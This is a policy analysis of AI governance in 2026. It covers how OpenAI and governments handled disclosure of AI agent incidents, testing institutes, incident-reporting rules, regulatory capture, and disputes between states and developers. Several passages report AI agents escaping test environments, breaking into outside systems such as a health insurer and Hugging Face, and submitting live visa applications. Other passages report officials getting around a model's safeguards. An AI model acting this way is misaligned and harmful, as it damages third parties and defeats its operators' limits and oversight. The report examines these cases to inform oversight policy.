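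OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Investigators need time to avoid false alarms, especially after a review that covered billions of agent runs. But the agency confirmed the flaw within five days of the email, including a weekend, and could have started a month earlier if OpenAI had sent what it already had.

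A strict notification deadline would have shortened the 29 days after discovery but not the 55 days before it, because such deadlines normally run from discovery. Pearlman reports that OpenAI found the Medicare case only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search its old records. Companies can discover incidents sooner only by monitoring their agents better. A council should therefore ask when an incident happened and how the company found it, as well as when the company reported it.

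On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour and six cases, which did not include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency after agent* explains that OpenAI has a slower process for incidents that affect outsiders, although it aims to give early public notice. There is a good reason to wait, since publicity about a flaw can attract attackers before the owner has fixed it. But someone who read the six reports that week could easily have thought they were the only cases.

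The Australian government had its own reasons to keep quiet. In the tabled messages, staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The messages also show that the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the case until nine days after the email. The institute was among the bodies best placed to understand it.

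OpenAI apologized and gave its explanation at the October hearing. The documents were better evidence of how the government handled the case, which a company witness could not have described. Senator Fatima Payman requested them, and the minister for government services released them nearly seven weeks after OpenAI testified and a week before the inquiry's deadline. The committee could have asked both officials and OpenAI sharper questions if it had received the documents before the hearing.

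### The American and British testing institutes

The US government tests models at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small office in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until Trump changed the terminology. In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also acting director of the centre.

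The centre used to publish assessments of models. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing them while the government put Trump's new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It kept testing models internally. The Associated Press found in November that it had not resumed publishing its research, although it had helped write guidance on AI incidents in October.

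Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and the public could not tell how much either had affected the findings unless the centre published them.

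Britain's AI Security Institute has a far larger budget than the American centre, which gets $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, puts it at almost six times, with more than three times the staff. The sources may be counting different years or different kinds of spending.

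The British institute also has more published results. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, and Anthropic released one with its Mythos and Fable models. Both cards list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre. This is good evidence that the companies give the British testers useful access. It is weaker evidence that the American testers are less skilled, because they may have found problems that nobody published, and Transformer counts them among the strongest technical staff in Washington.

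Neither institute can order a company to do anything, but British officials seem more likely than American ones to use the results. The British institute works with the country's National Cyber Security Centre, and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The American centre appears to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government imposed export controls on them in June. But Transformer concludes that the evaluation had little influence on the decision, which depended more on competing advisers around the president.

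These differences also affect other governments. A country without its own institute can read a published British finding and ask a company about it, but it can't use an American assessment that stays inside the government. System cards supply some of the missing information, but the developer writes them and decides how to describe what the outside testers found.

### The UN panel's reliance on developers' data

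The UN scientific panel has no laboratory and works from existing research. It warned in its preliminary report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel's claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from those same developers or people close to them. Their examples are scores on standard tests, known as benchmarks, and estimates of how quickly the tasks AI agents can complete are doubling in length.

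If the panel considers developers' self-assessment unreliable enough to warn about, it should explain why it accepts their figures elsewhere and how it has allowed for their bias. According to Tucker and colleagues, it explained neither. A government could therefore mistake the panel's estimate for independent confirmation of a company's claim when both come from the same measurements.

The figures may still be right, and the panel had reason to include them, since without developers' data it would have little to say about the newest models. Some of the data are easier to trust than others. Outsiders can often repeat a benchmark test on a released model, but not on one that only the company has. A company's admission that its agents broke into someone else's system is more credible than its assurance that a safeguard works, because the admission hurts the company.

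Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish how it assesses evidence and to use consistent language for its confidence in each conclusion. They also want it to publish the evidence it receives and its responses to expert feedback. These changes would help, but the panel could also mark the source of every important claim about a model.

Suppose a developer reports that its unreleased model refuses nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. The panel could record that it had low confidence in the result because the developer designed and ran the test and no outsider had repeated it. If the British institute later got a similar result, the panel could raise its confidence. It should raise it by less if the institute had used the developer's questions, since both tests would share any flaw in them.

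A report written this way would be harder to read and would contain many admissions that nobody independent had checked a claim. Governments could use those admissions to decide which tests to pay for. The panel could make them without breaching its mandate, which forbids it from recommending policy.

### The American protocol for reporting incidents

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had remained secure. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the episode sped up federal work on reporting.

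The Super Intelligence Force responded by demanding that developers disclose incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". At its meeting on 15 October, the force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to build a reporting system. The system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (where users get a model to ignore its safeguards), according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

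Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such escapes, although the force's demand sounds like a legal duty. Two days after the meeting, the force's chairman, Jay Clayton, cited the visa case as an example of why the force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

The National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and CAISSI's parent institute published more detailed guidance on 16 October. The guidance, which lists ten voluntary practices, defines a "super intelligence control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this definition excludes an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions.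 The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but didn't.

The definition is useful because it covers events that affect nobody outside the company, so no victim could report them. Reports of these events and of near-misses could show officials which controls fail repeatedly. The agencies also ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and work out the cause of each incident, which would make a later investigation much easier.

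Companies can ignore the US government's guidance on SI incidents, and they decide for themselves whether an action was "significant". Those that follow the guidance would send their reports to CAISSI and the National Security Agency. The last practice is to tell the public as early as feasible "where appropriate", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, so a congressional committee or a foreign government could still learn very little.

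Hoefer also points out that a frank report could help someone sue or prosecute the company, because it shows what engineers knew and which safeguards failed. Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise them for unintentional violations that they report promptly. That protection excludes accidents and crimes. An AI scheme could likewise protect reports of near-misses without excusing a company whose agents had broken into a hospital.

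### Mandatory reporting in California, New York and the EU

| Jurisdiction | What companies must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | Begins in January 2027 |
| European Union | "Serious incidents" involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay, with specific deadlines in the code of practice | In force |

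Illinois will also introduce a 72-hour rule at the start of 2027. All three American states define reportable incidents narrowly, mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the shorter deadlines will matter less than they appear to. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the definition.

The European rule is broader, but its scope is uncertain. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that future incidents may fall outside the law. Fischer and Presta are less sure that OpenAI had to report the attack. It killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and arguably did no serious harm to property. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

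There is also a dispute about models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale. If they are right, the Act would not cover many of the 2026 incidents, because those happened during tests.

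According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which found the report inadequate. The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October. In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, though some accounts call this an investigation. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could begin in December or January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

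In the Medicare case, if OpenAI had followed New York's 72-hour limit from 12 August, it would have filed a report by 15 August, almost four weeks before it emailed Australia. But the breach probably would not have met New York's definition, and any report would have gone to American officials, so Australia would still have depended on them or on OpenAI to pass it on.

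## Regulatory capture, and how other international bodies treat industry

Governments that depend on AI developers for information may adopt policies that suit those developers. Critics of the industry call this regulatory capture, but investors and rival companies also use the term for rules they dislike. Economists and political scientists define the term fairly precisely, and few of the accusations in AI policy fit their definition.

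### What counts as capture

The idea of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Established companies may want licensing, for example, because it keeps out new competitors. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although nearly everyone who writes about capture now cites it. An otherwise admiring essay in ProMarket lists the line quoted above first among the article's weaknesses, as an overclaim.

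Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman later defended a milder version of the theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains that rules that improve health or safety can still favour large companies. Big drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a new medicine is safe than small ones, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Because a useful rule may also hurt small competitors, a critic can't prove capture just by showing who gained.

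Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. By their definition, an industry captures regulation when it deliberately and repeatedly turns the rules, or the way officials apply them, away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

1. give a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
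2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. show that the industry wanted this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The first requirement is hard to meet because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could define it by the aims of laws that Congress has passed and courts have upheld. In Europe, researchers could use the aims of the EU's AI Act. The United States has no comparable federal law on frontier models, so critics there have to define the public interest themselves.

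Carpenter and Moss say the American case that comes closest to meeting all three requirements is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to decide which airlines could fly between states, but they have doubts about the evidence even there. The Board never let in a new major carrier in 40 years, according to *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall.

They are more sceptical of a letter that writers on capture have quoted for decades. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created a federal railroad commission, because the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". The letter is good evidence of what Olney expected, but not of what the commission did. Similarly, when an executive tells the Security Council that he wants regulation, his statement is good evidence of what he expects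 from regulation, but not of what it would do.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between weak and strong capture. Capture is weak when an industry makes a regulation less useful but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong when the public would do better to abolish it or replace it entirely. Stigler's followers often treated any sign of capture as a reason to deregulate, which makes sense only if the capture is strong.

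An industry can also capture policy by weakening or preventing rules. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive" capture. It would suit all the large AI companies, whereas barriers to entry help some of them at the expense of others.

### Lobbying, agreement and dependence

Lobbying is an attempt to influence policy and often fails, so it does not by itself amount to regulatory capture. Meta, for example, objected to the EU's code of practice and refused to sign it, but the Commission kept the code.

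A government can also agree with a company without having been captured by it. Australia's government had promised mandatory AI standards months before OpenAI told the Sydney hearing that it would support a duty to report incidents. The duty may benefit OpenAI, but the company's support didn't move the government to a position it would otherwise have rejected.

Dependence on industry's information is a separate problem because it can mislead officials without anyone intending it. If the UN scientific panel repeats a developer's incorrect test score, policy may suffer even if the developer published the score in good faith. This isn't capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, and it needs a different remedy, since independent tests would correct the score but a ban on gifts to officials would not.

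Dependence on industry makes capture easier. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, information asymmetry and the concentration of resources in a few companies as conditions that favour capture. Frontier AI has all three. A company that knows officials can't check its figures can more easily choose the ones that help it.

### What the research has found

The main study of how companies try to influence American AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), relies on 17 interviews from January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people from civil society in the United States, the EU and Britain. Wei and colleagues approached no one who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

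The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and which companies were trying to influence it. The interviewees then saw a table of possible channels of influence and picked the ones they thought mattered most. The researchers coded the transcripts and counted how many interviews named each channel.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
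| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through funding, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing coverage, for example through sponsored content | 7 |

Flooding officials with information came up in only one interview, while interviewees in four described donations and gifts as important. These counts reflect what interviewees noticed and don't measure how much each channel changed policy. The table may also have prompted some answers.

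Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, even though this is the kind of capture Stigler described and the one that dominates public debate. One of the three thought developers had no reason to do this yet because they had not made AI a commercial success. That was plausible in early 2024 but is much less so now that Anthropic has filed a prospectus for a stock-market listing.

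Most of the interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against drawing that conclusion from their work. The researchers didn't choose the sample at random, and they looked only for harmful corporate influence on policy in one country. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it would be to agree on Carpenter and Moss's first requirement.

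*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, a tactic known as information capture. It analyses 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

They found little sign of it. Comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the more formal arguments to their associations.

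Citations are an imperfect measure of information, because a developer can describe an unpublished test result without citing anything, and a regulator may have no other way to get that result. Tran and colleagues also studied only public submissions, and they acknowledge that AI companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Their results are good evidence against one kind of capture, but only in public submissions.

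Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a much darker view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, whose subtitle refers to "government complicity". According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they describe lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and lawmakers, political donations, officials who own shares in regulated companies, and former policymakers who go to work for the industry. Such conduct is worrying in itself and bears directly on Carpenter and Moss's third requirement. But a list of tactics can't meet their second requirement unless someone also shows which policy changed and what it would otherwise have been.

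### The case for keeping developers out

The argument for excluding developers from councils has four premises: developers have an interest in the outcome, their presence gives them influence, their influence shifts policy away from the public interest, and the public loses more from that shift than it gains from what developers know.

Developers clearly have an interest in the rules, but it doesn't always conflict with the public's. A developer has its own reasons to stop its agents from attacking strangers, since customers dislike unpredictable products and victims can sue. Developers also disagree with one another, as Delangue and Amodei did over open models. The case for excluding them is strongest on questions where their interests conflict most clearly with the public's, such as who pays for damage.

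The second premise is partly true. Speakers at a meeting can affect what it discusses, and Wei's experts named agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence. But excluding companies would leave most of the other channels open. A company could still fund research, hire former officials and send its chief executive to dinner at the White House. When a company appears before a council, there is at least a public record.

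Evidence from formal consultations is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite research finding that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, disproportionately influenced final federal rules. They also cite a study of 854 rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment mainly to protect themselves in court.

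The third premise is that influence makes policy worse, but influence can also correct mistakes. If officials propose a test that takes three months and a developer shows them one that finds the same flaws in three weeks, the public benefits along with the company. When the EU code's drafters made its rules on discrimination less demanding, they may have given in to lobbying, or they may have been respecting the limits of the AI Act. To tell which, a critic would need to know what independent experts would have written on their own.

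The fourth premise depends on whether officials can get the information some other way. *Regulatory capture and quality* presents a formal model in which an industry can spend money on two kinds of influence. One only changes an official's preferences, while the other also produces information that improves policy. In the model, the prospect of influence can encourage the industry to produce more information, so making officials immune to capture is not generally the best policy.

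A public body that limits developers' role loses less information when the law requires companies to supply it. The European Commission, for example, can demand documents and fine companies for misleading answers. The Security Council has no comparable system for questioning companies, so it depends much more on their willingness to talk, but it is also less able to check what they say.

The argument gives good reasons to keep developers from voting on the rules that bind them or writing the final text, but much weaker reasons to refuse to hear them. Other ways of learning from industry also have risks. In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel notes that staff exchanges can create a revolving door and that supervised trials of new products can lead to preferential treatment.

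### David Sacks's charge

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. Altman quickly made the same commitment on evaluators. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science council, replied on 13 September that they should "go ahead", arguing that their two companies were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission.

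Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints a post in which Sacks objected to suspending antitrust law, to an approval process that would override product liability, and to using evaluators from METR to police competitors who are not even at the frontier. He wrote that if the companies insisted on their preferred rules, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

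In August he had made a similar attack on the idea of an AI testing body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for their long queues. He expected models to wait in line for approval while China moved ahead.

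The charge has a respectable economic argument behind it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how established companies can gain market share by "raising their rivals' costs", and how campaigners with sincere worries can make this easier. The Townhall column argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit, but a start-up can't. Liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product does and would cost Anthropic more.

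The companies have responded to much of this criticism. When Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering, Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California law whose heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that a licensing system should spare smaller companies and open-source projects. On the question of a company slowing down alone, Amodei told the Security Council that managing the risks was bigger than any one company.

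The exemption for smaller companies is a good answer for start-ups, but it doesn't help Meta, which is far above any such threshold and has released powerful open models. Meta can afford an audit, but strict testing rules burden open models more than closed ones. The rules could therefore favour Anthropic and OpenAI, even if neither designed them to do so.

Other evidence suggests that barriers to entry aren't the main aim. An economist interviewed by Wei's team thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes central regulation, observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory protection against competitors in recent decades.

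Sacks complained that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and the Townhall column traces connections between Anthropic's early investors and groups that campaign for AI safety. METR says it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted computing credits and free access to models. One of Wei's interviewees thought AI auditors were already subject to "a bit of indirect influence" because they attend some of the same policy events as the industry. The obvious remedy is for a public body to choose the evaluators, but that would require something closer to the regulator Sacks opposes.

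### Do common testing standards meet the definition?

The executives' call for common testing standards can be judged against Carpenter and Moss's three requirements. One reasonable account of the public interest is that people are safer if independent experts test the most capable models before release. This account is defeasible because it would look wrong if the tests kept missing dangers that later caused incidents, or delayed useful models for months without finding anything. In Sacks's rival account, the public gains most from fast progress and competition, and courts deal with any harm.

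The second requirement isn't met under either account, because there is no testing regime that policy could have shifted toward. The Security Council adopted no testing standards after hearing the executives, and the United States chose a voluntary accord that lets each company pick its own auditor.

On the third requirement, the companies have plainly acted, but their intent is less clear. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies support AI regulation much less in private than in public. Altman also reversed his position on licensing between 2023 and 2025, which gives officials another reason to compare what OpenAI requests with what it later opposes. For now, the campaign is lobbying, and Sacks's charge is a prediction about what it might achieve.

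Capture could still occur when standards are written. A former congressional staffer told Wei's team that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. The staffer also said companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know more than officials do. A government could reduce both risks by having its own testing institute write the first draft and by publishing every change a developer requests.

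The three requirements also apply to the light regulation that Sacks prefers. If independent testing is in the public interest, voluntary self-policing falls short of that interest and benefits the companies that signed the accord, so the second requirement is arguably met. But nobody has shown that the companies caused the policy, and Trump and many of his supporters opposed regulation for their own reasons. Neither side has proved capture, though those who fear weak rules can at least point to an actual policy.

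Governments can also use testing and liability together. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that from 9 December the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. The AI Act also applies. The new liability rules compensate only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face could not have used them to recover its losses.

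### How four international bodies treat industry

Governments have had to decide how close to let other industries come, and they have reached very different answers.

| Body | Industry's position | Who makes the decisions | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO tobacco convention | Kept at a distance | Governments | Limits on contact between officials and companies |
| International Labour Organization | Employers vote | Governments, employers and workers | Workers have as many votes as employers |
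| Montreal Protocol | Company experts sit on a technical panel | Governments | Public declarations of interests, and no policy advice from the panel |
| International Telecommunication Union | Companies pay to join and help write standards | Governments on treaties and policy matters, with companies involved in technical standards | Companies cannot vote on treaties |

### Tobacco companies at a distance

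Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, in force since 2005, requires governments to protect their health policies from the "vested interests of the tobacco industry". In 2008 the member governments adopted guidelines that treat the industry's conflict with public health as irreconcilable. Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, and in public where possible. Governments should refuse the industry's money and draft laws, and keep its employees out of their delegations.

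Governments had good reason for this. American lawsuits had exposed internal documents showing that tobacco companies had worked for years to undermine the WHO, often through groups that looked independent.

The WHO estimates that the share of adults who use tobacco fell from about one in three in 2000 to one in five in 2022. Taxes, smoking bans and changing attitudes all helped, so it is hard to say how much the rules on contact with the industry contributed. Companies also found ways around those rules. In 2017 Reuters published internal documents from Philip Morris International that described a campaign to influence delegates to the convention from outside the meeting rooms.

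Tobacco is a poor guide to whether governments should exclude AI developers. Doctors could measure the harm from cigarettes without the manufacturers' help, and cigarettes harm people when used as intended. AI has many valuable uses, and developers hold much of the evidence about its dangers. Officials who want a safeguard changed also have to discuss it with the people who built it.

The limits on contact would be easier to apply to AI developers. A government could publish records of its meetings with them, refuse gifts and decline to use a company's draft of a law. According to the University of Edinburgh, Birhane's team also recommends learning from campaigns against tobacco, including their calls for binding rules on dealings between government and industry. Under the tobacco guidelines, governments should also demand information from companies about their products and lobbying, so limiting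 contact with an industry need not leave a government less informed about it.

### Employers' votes at the International Labour Organization

Each member state of the International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference. Two represent the government, one represents employers and one represents workers. They vote individually, so a country's employer delegate can vote against its government delegates.

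A new labour treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. If every delegate votes, employers have a quarter, which is too few to block a treaty alone but enough if about a sixth of the government delegates join them. If a treaty is adopted, each state decides whether to ratify it.

The conference has adopted more than 190 treaties this way. All 187 member states have ratified the one against the worst forms of child labour. Employers can't easily dismiss a treaty as unworkable when their own delegates supported it. But they can also obstruct the ILO's work. In 2012 they blocked its yearly review of how individual countries were applying the treaties, because they disputed whether one of the treaties protects the right to strike. In 2023 the ILO's governing body referred that question to the International Court of Justice.

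The arrangement works because employers face an organised opponent. Trade unions have members, elect leaders and know what happens in workplaces. No comparable organisation can speak for everyone AI might harm. The victims of the 2026 incidents included a technology company and a national health insurer, and future victims could be almost anyone.

Employers are also numerous, whereas a few frontier developers could fill all the industry seats on an AI body. Giving developers votes would be risky unless another group could oppose them effectively. Governments could still copy the principle that affected people should have equal standing, by giving them as much speaking time as developers and a chance to reply.

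### Company engineers under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel tells governments which substitutes are available and what they cost. Many of the experts on the panel and its committees have worked for companies that make or use the chemicals. They serve as individuals, disclose their interests publicly and do not recommend policy. Governments do not approve a summary of the panel's work line by line, as they do at the IPCC.

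A separate panel, mostly scientists from universities and government laboratories, assesses the damage to the ozone layer. Company engineers can therefore say whether a new refrigerant works without also deciding how much damage is acceptable.

Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by around 2040. Engineers from electronics companies helped show that factories could clean circuit boards without the harmful solvents. But some of the substitutes that companies sold turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to amend the treaty in 2016 to reduce them.

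This is the most useful of the four models for AI because it separates two questions that company experts are not equally fit to answer. Independent scientists could assess how dangerous an AI model is, while developers' engineers explain which safeguards are practical and how long they take to build. The UN scientific panel does not separate these questions.

Following the ozone example for AI is difficult for two reasons. First, outsiders could measure ozone with satellites and ground instruments, but they can't measure an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. Second, many of the ozone experts came from companies that bought the chemicals and would happily have used something else. An AI panel could look for similar people at banks, hospitals and airlines, which have reason to want reliable models and don't profit from selling them.

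### Companies as members of the International Telecommunication Union

The International Telecommunication Union has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies and universities. A large company generally pays at least 31,800 Swiss francs a year for full membership of the part that sets technical standards. Its engineers can then propose and help write standards. Technical standards usually pass by consensus, but governments have the final say on those with policy or regulatory implications. Only governments can vote on treaties, such as the one that allocates radio frequencies.

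Companies' participation has helped produce standards that let networks and devices from different manufacturers work together. The standards are voluntary, but some poorer countries adopt them as national policy because they lack the staff to write their own. The companies that write the standards therefore influence policy in those countries. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing standards for facial recognition. Human rights groups had much less chance to influence the texts, since few can spare the money or engineers to take part.

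Telecommunications companies need compatible products, so each has a reason to accept a standard that works for the others. Safety tests give AI developers a different incentive. Each developer gains from a test that its own models can pass, so they could agree on one that is too easy.

The ITU is therefore a good guide for agreeing on a common format for incident reports or a shared method of recording what an agent did, but a poor one for deciding how dangerous a model may be before its developer has to withhold it. Such a limit would plainly have regulatory implications, and the ITU already leaves standards of that kind to governments.

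## The power of states over developers and of developers over states

Rules about seats and votes determine who has formal authority, the legal right to decide. Others may have practical control, the ability to bring about or prevent an outcome. A government may have the right to block a dangerous model but not know it exists. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off without asking anyone.

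In a 1997 model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, a manager has the right to overrule an employee but often approves whatever the employee proposes, because the employee knows more about the options. Governments are in much the same position with AI developers, who have the models and the engineers as well as the knowledge. Governments also have power over developers through contracts, borders and police.

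### Why a meeting is rarely only a consultation

A government that asks a developer for advice often has other business with it. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The US government also regulates AI exports, and by March 2026 Anthropic had sued it.

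Governments invest in the industry's infrastructure too. In 2025 the US Energy Department chose four federal sites for AI data centres. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, helps fund Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture.

These relationships overlapped in one week of September 2026. On the 23rd, Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council, where the United States has a permanent seat. Two days later an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to blacklist his company, Anthropic, and on the 29th he signed the White House accord alongside Trump. An executive in that position can hardly speak to American officials purely as an expert. Other executives have reason to be careful too, because the California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI.

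### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a smaller group. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend access for "any foreign national", including its own foreign employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Chow (2026) writes in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that the Commerce Department acted after officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards.

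Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It described the weakness as narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Under export law, letting a foreigner inside the United States use controlled technology can count as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees there.

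The decision applied only to foreigners, so American customers could have kept both models. But Anthropic didn't try to sort its users by nationality and switched the models off for everybody for 18 days. Sorting users would have been difficult, because many people reach a model through another company's software, which passes on their requests automatically.

This is one of the clearest cases of a state imposing its will on a frontier developer. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied. However, the government relied on the company's practical control over its closed models. The same order to a developer of open models would have had little effect on the copies already in circulation.

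It is harder to tell whether the order was justified. If users can get round the safeguards on a model that is good at hacking, the government has reasonable grounds to act quickly. But Anthropic says officials did not share their detailed evidence even with the company, and the government's own testing centre seems to have had little influence on the decision. Washington had the authority and the means to stop the models that evening, but outsiders can't tell whether it knew enough to use that power well.

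### The Pentagon and Anthropic's terms of use

The other big dispute of 2026 was over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic's terms had always barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

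The dates below come from the California court's order, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* and, for the last entry, Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept the clause |
| 27 February | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with it |
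| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation while it hears the case |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
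| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

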